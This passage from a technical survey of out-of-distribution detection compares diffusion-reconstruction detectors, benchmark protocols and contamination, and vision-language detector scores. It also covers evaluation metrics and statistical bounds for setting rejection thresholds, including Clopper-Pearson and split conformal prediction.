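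In this case, the reconstruction error doesn't capture the denoiser's uncertainty. A noisy value near 0 could have come from either sheet, so the plausible clean values are spread out. Noisy unfamiliar inputs land near 0 more often than noisy familiar ones. Javid and colleagues proved that the average spread is larger for unfamiliar inputs at every intermediate noise level, including those where the reconstruction error gives the wrong order. A small change to a value near 0 also affects the denoiser's output more than the same change elsewhere, so a detector can estimate the spread by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes.

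EigenScore uses this spread as its signal. It estimates the few directions in which the plausible clean images vary most, adds up the variances along them at several noise levels, and treats a large total as a sign of an unfamiliar input. DUO takes its measurements inside the network instead, because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how one intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three largest components of that response. It then combines this sensitivity with the reconstruction error, after standardizing both on familiar images:

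score = γ × error + (1 − γ) × sensitivity.

DUO uses rotated and flipped copies of familiar images, instead of real unfamiliar images, to choose the layer and the weight γ. This works to the extent that the copies affect the two signals in the same way as real unfamiliar inputs. The resulting γ was 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA, so DUO relies much less on reconstruction for the dataset where reconstruction is misleading.

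The theorem about the two sheets covers ideal denoisers, and Javid and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show which layer of a trained network carries the signal. The case for DUO therefore depends on its experiments.

### A comparison on twelve pairs of datasets

Javid and colleagues used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA in turn as the familiar data and tested it against the other three. The table gives the average AUROC over all twelve pairs, the AUROCs for four of them (familiar data first), and the seconds needed per image on an Nvidia A100 processor.

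| Method | Average | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, CelebA | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 0.584 | 0.545 | 0.558 | 0.480 | 0.484 | – |
| LMD | 0.771 | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.595 | 190.85 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.817 | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.496 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.427 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.897 | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.544 | 0.28 |

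Correcting the diffusion likelihood for image complexity did not help; the corrected score averaged 0.576. Three repaired likelihood scores from normalizing flows, including typicality and DoSE, averaged about 0.70. All the methods that rebuild images scored higher.

The averages include some pairs of datasets on which the detectors nearly fail. DDPM-OOD trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of 0.462 against CIFAR-10, slightly worse than guessing. DUO scored 0.657 on the same pair and 0.544 on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which is little better than guessing. About two-thirds of DUO's lead over EigenScore comes from the three pairs whose unfamiliar images are house numbers, and the two methods are practically equal on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Each pair had only 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar test images, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of almost 0.02, and differences as small as that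 between 0.657 and 0.642 mean little.

DiffPath, which tracks how the denoiser's output changes as noise is added, had the best score on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, 0.887. But its diffusion model was trained on CelebA, the dataset meant to be unfamiliar, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on data from a truly new source.

On average, DUO's two parts do better together than alone. The reconstruction error alone averaged 0.704 and the sensitivity alone 0.856. But on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, adding the misleading reconstruction error lowered the sensitivity's score from 0.899 to 0.839.

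The comparison also depends on how each method's settings are chosen. Shoushtari and colleagues reported an average of 0.869 for EigenScore, but they chose its settings separately for each pair, using validation data that included unfamiliar images. This tuning accounts for most of the difference on CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where they reported 0.700 instead of 0.427. When Javid and colleagues chose DUO's layer and noise levels using one extra unfamiliar dataset, its average rose to 0.920.

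DDPM-OOD probably looks weaker here than it is. The timing test gave it 350 network evaluations per image, compared with the 5,050 that Graham and colleagues described. On the six pairs that both papers tested, its AUROC averages 0.940 in Graham and colleagues' paper and 0.910 in the DUO comparison. DUO still leads on those pairs, with 0.975. The version with 5,050 evaluations would presumably take much longer than 3.62 seconds.

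DUO needs 197 evaluations, but it takes about a thirtieth of EigenScore's time because most of them are independent and can run in parallel. Like the other methods, it requires a diffusion model trained on the familiar data, and training one may be impractical with few images.

### Rebuilding medical images

Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) compared two detectors in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*. One rebuilds medical images with a diffusion model of healthy cases. The other, their own method, only adds noise to an image, in five steps, and records the network's noise estimates and how fast they change. The near-OOD test images showed classes missing from the training data, such as a disease, and the far-OOD images came from other medical datasets.

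The rebuilding detector averaged AUROCs of 0.758 on near-OOD images and 0.774 on far-OOD images, and took 940 milliseconds per image. The team's method averaged 0.833 and 0.937 and took 55 milliseconds. Much of its near-OOD advantage came from a larger set of training images. When the team trained their model on each familiar dataset separately, as they did for the rebuilding detector, its near-OOD average fell to 0.778, but its far-OOD average rose to 0.983.

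Abdi and colleagues note that a diffusion model can rebuild diseased tissue so faithfully that the detector misses it. But subtracting the rebuilt scan from the original can show a doctor where the two differ, whereas their own method gives only a single score for the whole image.

### What a good reconstruction leaves unknown

A low reconstruction error is evidence that an input resembles the training data in the respects that the error measures. Like the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, it does not measure whether the predicted label is right.

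Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 familiar photographs correctly, and the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. If the reconstruction error is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, the detector will accept about 95 of the 100 wrong answers, and the error rate among accepted inputs will still be about 10%. The detector can also reject good predictions. For example, the reconstruction model may poorly rebuild a photograph of a cat in front of an unusual carpet, even though the classifier recognizes the cat easily.

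Reconstruction error is not a probability. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) warn against reading it as a calibrated chance that something is abnormal. A developer can't interpret an error of 0.05 without knowing what errors familiar inputs produce. Relating the error to the chance of a wrong label also requires labelled examples, as calibrating a classifier does.

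In some systems, the reconstruction error is itself the prediction whose reliability must be judged. Pitsiorlas, Arvanitakis and Kountouris (2024), in *Trustworthy Intrusion Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on records of network traffic and flagged a connection as an attack when its reconstruction error exceeded 0.07. About 91% of the flagged connections were attacks, but the system missed 36% of all attacks. To judge how reliable each verdict was, they measured the Mahalanobis distance from the connection's code to the nearest training code. They then correlated this distance with the prediction error, defined as the gap between the true label (1 for an attack, 0 for normal traffic) and the normalized reconstruction error.

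The correlation between the distance and prediction error was 0.45 overall, so the distance accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that error. The correlation was 0.57 among false alarms but only 0.07 among missed attacks. Pitsiorlas and colleagues conclude that the distance can help reduce false alarms, but their evidence is indirect. A false alarm is normal traffic with label 0, so its prediction error is its reconstruction error, and the 0.57 shows only that distance and reconstruction error rise together within that group. To decide which alarms to check, a security team needs to know whether false alarms have larger distances than real attacks, and an AUROC between those two groups would measure that.

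## Comparing signals across datasets and why their rankings change

The detection results so far come from different models, datasets and settings, so comparing them doesn't show which signal is best. A benchmark makes the comparison fairer by keeping everything except the detector the same. Even then, a detector that ranks first on one dataset often does badly on another.

### The standard protocol

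Zhang and colleagues built OpenOOD v1.5 after reviewing more than 100 papers on OOD detection, whose choices of test data followed no consistent pattern. A test in their benchmark has four steps:

1. The tester fixes a classifier and a set of familiar test images. For ImageNet, this can be a ready-made ResNet-50 and 45,000 of ImageNet's own validation images.
2. The tester chooses several unfamiliar test sets and sorts them into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, another collection of small photographs of objects. The far-OOD sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
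3. If a detector has adjustable settings, the tester chooses them on separate validation images, some familiar and some unfamiliar.
4. The tester computes AUROC and FPR95 for the familiar images against each unfamiliar set, then averages the results within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unfamiliar sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by what the images show. ImageNet has too many classes for that, so they sorted its unfamiliar sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by definition, but they can be easier on CIFAR-100, where the MSP scored an AUROC of 0.803 on near-OOD images and 0.778 on far-OOD ones.

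The table gives average AUROCs for six detectors, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ASH removes many of a network's internal activations and rescales the rest before computing an energy score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
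| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the six on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector leads on CIFAR-10 but falls below the plain MSP on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Changing the network also changes the order. ASH lost much of its advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a transformer, whereas the relative Mahalanobis distance did better on transformers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most detectors with convolutional networks in mind.

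### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

A benchmark also needs unfamiliar images that don't show any of the classes the model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scene collection because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Overlap is a bigger problem for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover much of what people photograph.

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual test sets and counted those that contained an object from an ImageNet class. The share was 59.5% for Places, 57.0% for Species, 41.6% for SSB-hard and 25.6% for Textures, but only 2.5% for a set of iNaturalist plants. In some cases the class labels overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In others, an object from an ImageNet class is in the picture by chance, such as the oranges behind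 a flying fox.

These images penalize good models. In the flying fox photograph, a strong transformer confidently recognized the oranges. The benchmark counts this as a false positive, but it counts a weaker ResNet-50's low-confidence guess of "squirrel monkey" as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with the MSP and 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors.

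The NINCO test set has 5,879 images in 64 classes, all checked by hand. OpenOOD v1.5 uses it for near-OOD detection on ImageNet, but still uses SSB-hard as well. If 41.6% of SSB-hard images show familiar objects, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images should have an FPR95 of about 40% on that set (0.416 × 0.95). A lower figure would mean that the detector rejects many images it should accept.

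*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) applied 21 detectors to one strong classifier, EVA-02. The lowest FPR95 on SSB-hard was 33.1%. Across 15 test sets, seven detectors came first at least once, although the classifier and the familiar images stayed the same.

Their own test set comes from ImageNet itself. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without any ImageNet class. Annotators examined these and found 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish, whose official label was "electric ray". Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the rest were too ambiguous to use.

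The best detector for EVA-02 had an FPR95 of 65.0% on the 655 images, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. These images are hard cases because the people who assembled ImageNet mistook each of them for an example of a known class. They also come from the same collection process as the familiar images, so a detector can't use differences in photographic style to tell them apart. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar mistakes, and a classifier may have learned from them to label barbs as electric rays.

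The choice of metric affects how hard a dataset looks. The best AUROC on the 655 images was 0.842, slightly higher than the 0.833 on the IN1k-OOD test set. But the 655 images were much harder by FPR95 (65.0%, against 48.2% on IN1k-OOD).

### Seventeen kinds of familiar image

Most benchmarks vary the unfamiliar images and keep the same few familiar datasets. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) varies the familiar data instead. It uses vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space. A developer can turn such a model into a classifier by writing a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and assigning each image to the class with the closest caption. The cosine similarity between image and caption serves as the logit.

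The comparison covers seven detectors on 17 datasets, all with one model, CLIP. Four of the detectors are the MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance. MCM is the MSP at a much higher temperature, and GL-MCM adds the same measurement for parts of the image. NegLabel compares the image with the class names and with thousands of other words from WordNet, a large dictionary database. The table gives FPR95 in percent for six of the datasets, then the average and worst results over 16 of them. Those results leave out the 17th, a texture dataset, because it overlapped with its own set of unfamiliar images.

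| Familiar images | MSP | Max. logit | Energy | MCM | GL-MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68 | 75 | 97 | 61 | 51 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 77 | 2 | 21 | 23 | 47 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 22 | 98 | 88 | 0 | 38 |
| Clipart | 82 | 97 | 100 | 85 | 82 | 37 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 87 | 65 | 78 | 83 | 68 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (digits) | 35 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
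| Average | 63.7 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst | 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 | 89 |

Every detector has an FPR95 above 80% on at least one dataset. The Mahalanobis distance has the best average and makes almost no mistakes on satellite images. But when the familiar data are ImageNet, it accepts 96% of unfamiliar images. NegLabel ranks first on ImageNet but last on CIFAR-100.

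De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two other vision-language models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, using five detectors and 13 groups of familiar data. Changing the model changed the best detector in 7 of the 13 groups. In 33 of the 39 combinations of model and data group, the best detector stayed ahead in more than 95% of random resamples.

Some of the bad results may be due more to the test than to the detector. Many of the familiar datasets share one pool of unfamiliar images, drawn from sets such as SSB-hard and iNaturalist, and nobody removed images whose categories also appear in the familiar data. A photograph of a dog may therefore count as unfamiliar to a model whose known classes include clip-art dogs. The maximum logit exceeds 80% only on clip art, paintings, sketches and infographics, where this overlap is likely. The failures of the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance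 on ImageNet don't depend on such drawings, although contamination in SSB-hard affects the ImageNet row. The reversals between datasets are much too large for contamination alone to explain.

### Level and sharpness

De la Jara and colleagues explain the reversals with two quantities. Let z_k be the cosine similarity between an image and the caption for class k. Then

- level = max_k z_k
- sharpness = max_k z_k − average of z_k over all classes.

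Level measures how well the image matches its best caption, and sharpness measures how far that caption stands out from the others. Suppose one photograph has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.19 to three captions, and another has 0.20, 0.10 and 0.09. Their levels are 0.30 and 0.20, but both have a sharpness of 0.07, which is the highest similarity minus the mean of all three.

The maximum logit is the level. MCM, like any softmax score at a high temperature, depends almost entirely on sharpness. With K classes and temperature T,

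MCM ≈ 1/K + sharpness / (K × T).

At T = 1, both photographs have an MCM score of 0.357, so MCM does not separate them. The energy score behaves differently here than with an ordinary classifier because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1 and differ little from one another. The score is therefore close to log K plus their average, and depends on how well the image matches all the captions, including hundreds unrelated to it.

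This explains why FPR95 on CUB-200 was 23% with MCM and 2% with the maximum logit. All 200 captions name birds. A photograph of a bird probably matches many of them well, so the best match doesn't stand out much, while a photograph of something else matches none of them. MCM discards the overall level of the match scores, which separates the two kinds of photograph almost perfectly.

On ImageNet, MCM does better than the maximum logit, with 61% against 75% (lower is better). ImageNet's 1,000 captions cover so many subjects that an unfamiliar photograph often matches one of them fairly well, but a familiar photograph more often matches one caption clearly better than the rest. When De la Jara and colleagues tested subsets of ImageNet's classes, the maximum logit's disadvantage grew with the number of classes. The list of labels can therefore change the ranking even when the images stay the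 same.

NegLabel's performance also depends on what its extra words cover. It lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points relative to MCM on ImageNet, but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 on MNIST. The method is supposed to choose words suited to the familiar data, yet about 90% of the words it chose for other datasets were also chosen for ImageNet.

### Combining the signals

De la Jara and colleagues propose a combined detector, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG). It takes any existing detector and adds level and sharpness, each measured both for the whole image and for parts of it. It converts all three scores into percentiles among familiar images and keeps the lowest:

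CEG = min(percentile of the original score, percentile of level, percentile of sharpness).

If an image is at the 60th percentile on the original score, the 70th on sharpness and the 2nd on level, its CEG score is 0.02. One unusual value is enough to reject it. Fitting the percentiles requires about 1,000 unlabeled familiar images and no unfamiliar ones.

On five datasets with CLIP, CEG lowered the average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 38.1% to 28.8% for GL-MCM. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3, so the choice of original detector mattered less. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised MCM's FPR95 to 54.1%, so the improvement did not come merely from having more ways to reject an image.

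The team developed CEG on smaller samples of the same five datasets, then applied it to SigLIP2 and PE-Core without changing its settings. CEG lowered MCM's average FPR95 on both models but made five of the ten individual results worse. In a wider test with nine model versions, CEG raised FPR95 in 55 of 135 cases, by up to 16 points. A milder version, which gives the original score two-thirds of the weight, raised it in 14 cases, by at most about 1 point. The team chose that weight after seeing the earlier failures, so the milder version could do worse on new data.

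Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that no method of adjusting scores can help on every dataset. Suppose the original score ranks input x above input y, and the adjusted score reverses them. On a dataset where all familiar inputs are like x and all unfamiliar ones are like y, the adjustment lowers AUROC from 1 to 0. An adjustment that never changes the order avoids this risk but leaves AUROC unchanged.

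The theorem allows unrealistic datasets, so it does not show how often a useful adjustment will fail in practice. Wang and Xiao also tested a rule for moving an image's features towards a known class. It raised AUROC on held-out data from the original benchmark, but with the same settings it consistently lowered AUROC on the target benchmarks.

### Unusual features, uncertain labels and foreign inputs

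Li, Lu and colleagues argue that better combinations of signals cannot solve the underlying problem. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based detectors measure whether the model is uncertain which label to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, which may not include what distinguishes them from anything else.

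To illustrate this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the unfamiliar images. The network could tell cats from vehicles without learning to tell cats from dogs, and it gave both animals similar features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

They then tested how much information the features of larger networks contain about whether an image is familiar or unfamiliar. For four ImageNet classifiers, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both kinds of images and tested it on new ones. They call this classifier an oracle because a real detector has no access to the unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the hardest test sets. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of carefully checked images from other classes, its AUROC was still more than 5 points below perfect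 when it used features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data.

This remaining error is good evidence that some familiar and unfamiliar images have very similar features. Li, Lu and colleagues call it irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong because the oracle is linear, and a method that draws curved boundaries might separate the groups better.

A second experiment used both groups of images to find the directions in feature space that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance. Keeping only those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, which shows how much a detector loses when the features that matter aren't known. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset often made the detector worse on others.

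Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with vision-language models. When NegLabel used a language model's list of likely alternatives to each ImageNet class, the average FPR95 on their 655 images was 58.6%. When it used the correct names of the unfamiliar objects instead, the models could recognize most of the images as unfamiliar, and FPR95 fell to 13.8%.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs supplies some of this knowledge, but only for inputs like the examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. In another experiment, training a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain on outside images improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on altered images of the old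 classes by more than 10%.

### When users care about errors and not about origin

One reply to Li, Lu and colleagues is that many users need to know whether a prediction is right, not where the input came from. A detector that accepts an unfamiliar image does no harm if the model labels the image correctly.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. It uses a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Logit-based detectors accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another dataset, SNLI, and the paper counts this as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have been right about many of these pairs.

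The reverse also happens. In one OpenOOD test, the detector must accept pictures of known classes even when they are corrupted, drawn in an unusual style or newly collected. With a ResNet-50, adding these pictures to the familiar group lowered the MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 0.760 to 0.608. Zhang and colleagues treat this drop as a weakness, because a person would still recognize the objects. But the network labelled only 54% of the enlarged familiar group correctly, so a detector that passed this test perfectly would accept wrong labels for the other 46%.

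The reply does not apply to images of new classes, because every label the model can choose for them is wrong. Detecting that such an image is foreign therefore also detects an error.

FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, tests the reply by judging confidence scores on how well they catch a classifier's failures, whatever the cause. Li, Sha and colleagues summarize its results as showing that better OOD detection did not necessarily mean better failure detection. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from tests on 17 datasets, where the plain MSP was often better at finding a vision-language model's mistakes than scores designed for OOD detection. In the tests by De la Jara and colleagues, however, the MSP had the second-worst average of the seven detectors at finding unfamiliar images.

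Dong and colleagues check the predicted label against examples to improve on the MSP. They average the features of 16 training images for each class, measure how similar the input is to the average for its predicted class, and add that similarity to the MSP. This check resembles the trust score and raised the AUROC for detecting errors by up to 9 points over existing methods.

The reply is correct for users who want to catch errors, but it does not justify relying on OOD detectors. For these users, a detector's ranking on an OOD benchmark is a poor guide to which one to use.

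### Scoring errors and outliers together

A deployed model receives familiar inputs that it may mislabel and inputs that it should not label at all. Li, Sha and colleagues therefore test with both kinds of input together, using the pair of scores and thresholds described earlier.

They measure the result with two rates. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of familiar inputs that are accepted with the correct label. Their measure DS-F1 combines the two:

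DS-F1 = the highest value of 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) over all pairs of thresholds.

Suppose there are 1,000 familiar inputs, and the system accepts 700 that it labels correctly, 100 that it labels wrongly, and 200 unfamiliar inputs. Precision and recall are both 0.70, so the formula gives 0.70 for this pair of thresholds. A second measure, DS-AURC, similarly extends the area under the risk-coverage curve by counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error and using the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage.

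By these measures, using two scores can never do worse than using one, because a tester can set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its direction. With a CIFAR-100 network, adding the ViM score to the MSP lowered DS-AURC from 0.368 to 0.321 against far-OOD images, but only from 0.202 to 0.198 against near-OOD images.

Both measures also use thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test answers. In a more realistic experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images. They then applied those thresholds to test data in which the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. The second score, ReAct, limits unusually large activations in the network before computing an energy score. The table gives the F1 score on the test data, in percent.

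| Where the thresholds came from | MSP alone | ReAct alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

With thresholds chosen on the validation data, using both scores was 1.1 points better than using ReAct alone. Choosing the thresholds on the test data instead added 5.9 points, far more than the second score did. An operator is likely to get a lower DS-F1 than the published one, because the inputs used to set the thresholds will differ from those that arrive later.

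### What AUROC and FPR95 leave out

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common bad inputs are, but the usefulness of a detector does. Let b be the share of inputs that are bad. Then

share of rejections that are correct = b × (1 − FPR) / [b × (1 − FPR) + (1 − b) × (1 − TPR)].

A detector with an FPR95 of 40% accepts 95% of good inputs and rejects 60% of bad ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

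| Bad inputs | Bad inputs rejected | Good inputs rejected | Rejections that are correct | Accepted inputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 495 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 350 | 84% | 15% |

With the same detector and FPR95, about nine in ten rejections are false alarms when bad inputs are rare. When bad inputs are common, most rejections are justified, but 15% of the accepted inputs are still bad.

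Some measures do depend on the proportions, including DS-AURC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which OpenOOD also reports. But a benchmark's proportions come from the sizes of its datasets. For ImageNet, 45,000 familiar images are tested alongside 49,000 from SSB-hard or 5,879 from NINCO, and neither ratio was meant to match a real application.

FPR95 is also usually computed with a threshold set on the familiar test images. An operator has to set the threshold on earlier data, so the share of familiar inputs accepted later may not be 95%. Choosing other settings on test images can leak information in the same way. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original papers on ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance did this, which makes their results too optimistic.

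OpenOOD's separate validation images reduce this problem but do not remove it. For the CIFAR datasets, the unfamiliar validation images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and other classes of Tiny ImageNet serve as a near-OOD test set. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) used these validation images to fit the weights of its detector. The detector therefore learned from the same collection of photographs as that test set, although it saw none of the test classes. In real use, an operator usually knows less than this about the unfamiliar inputs that will arrive.

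An average over datasets can also hide the result that matters for a particular use. In the comparison by De la Jara and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had a better average FPR95 than NegLabel (34.9% against 36.5%, where lower is better) but a worse worst case (96% against 89%). Someone who classifies satellite images would need the result for those images, on which the Mahalanobis distance scored 0% and NegLabel 38%. De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, and testing again whenever the familiar data or the model changes.

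Small differences may be due to chance. If a test set has n unfamiliar images and the true false positive rate is p, Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of the measured rate, for a fixed threshold, as

√(p × (1 − p) / n).

With 655 images and an FPR95 of 65%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 points in each direction. That is small compared with the 48-point gap between this test set and NINCO, but larger than the 2.8-point gap between the two best detectors on one of the networks. However, testing both detectors on the same images usually makes the comparison between them more precise.

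The formula treats every image as an independent draw, which understates the uncertainty when many images come from the same class. For NINCO's 5,879 images and an FPR95 of 16.9%, it gives a standard error of only 0.5 points. But those images come from 64 classes, and a detector that confuses one sea creature with an ImageNet class will probably do so in most photographs of it. More photographs of the same 64 classes would reduce the calculated standard error but wouldn't show how the detector handles other classes.

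## Setting a rejection threshold with a statistical guarantee

A developer can use the risk-coverage curve on held-out data to choose the lowest threshold with an acceptable error rate, but that measured error rate may be low by luck. For example, a model that is wrong on 2% of accepted inputs would still get all of 100 accepted held-out predictions right 13% of the time, since 0.98^100 = 0.13. To promise users an error rate, the developer needs an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for this luck.

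### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the developer fixes the threshold before looking at any labels, and the held-out cases are independent draws from the source that the model will face in use. If the threshold accepts n of them and k turn out wrong, the upper bound b on the true error rate is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, the true error rate is at or below b with at least 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

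With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. To claim an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, the developer needs 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 accepted cases without an error. One error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and two errors raise it to 628. If the threshold accepts 60% of inputs, the developer needs about 500 labelled cases to get 299 accepted ones.

Simpler formulas need far more data. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a 2026 paper on scientific question answering, uses Hoeffding's inequality. With n accepted cases, the probability that the measured error rate is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Getting within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take 18,445 accepted cases. The number is this large because the bound has to hold for every possible error rate, so it doesn't account for low error rates varying less from sample to sample.

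### The price of trying many thresholds

Developers usually try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most inputs, which makes it more likely that an unsafe threshold passes the test by chance. If 20 thresholds were all slightly unsafe and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same data are not independent, but the chance that at least one unsafe threshold passes can still exceed 5%.

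*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a binary search to limit the number of thresholds tested. The algorithm sorts m labelled cases by confidence and computes the bound for the middle threshold. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, which accepts more inputs; otherwise it tries a higher one. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps (log₂ m rounded up), and each step uses δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ. The chance that any bound fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is δ. With 5,000 labelled cases, the search takes 13 steps, and the number of error-free cases needed to claim an error rate of at most 1% rises from 299 to 554.

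The argument has a gap because the binomial bound assumes the threshold is chosen without looking at the errors, while the search chooses each threshold after seeing the errors at earlier ones. For a CIFAR-10 network, the algorithm accepted 78% of images, with error rates of 0.79% on the images used for the search and 0.92% on a reserved set. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence, but the 0.79% rate corresponds to 31 errors in about 3,911 accepted images, and their formula then gives a bound of roughly 1.5%.

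Later work offers several ways to avoid the gap:

- The developer can list the thresholds in advance and divide δ among them. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, does this for 315 combinations of method, threshold and calibration budget. At δ = 0.05/315, a claim of 1% takes 871 error-free cases.
- The developer can choose a threshold on one set of labelled cases and compute its bound on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this option, which needs no correction but leaves fewer cases for each step.
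- The developer can test thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use the full δ at every step. This works because the scan can select an unsafe threshold only by first passing the earliest unsafe one, which happens with probability at most δ.

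The strictest thresholds accept few cases, so an ordered scan may fail immediately for lack of data. *I-CALM* (2026), which applies the scan to language models, therefore sets several starting points in advance. A developer can also take the threshold from the calibration scores, for example by using the score of the 300th most confident case. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) proves that the binomial bound still holds if the rank is fixed in advance and the case that sets the threshold is left out of the count.

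### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. Instead of accepting or rejecting one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on:

1. For each held-out case, compute a score that is high when the model does badly, such as one minus the softmax probability of the true label.
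2. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1) × (1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where α is the error target. This is the cutoff.
3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels whose score is at or below the cutoff.

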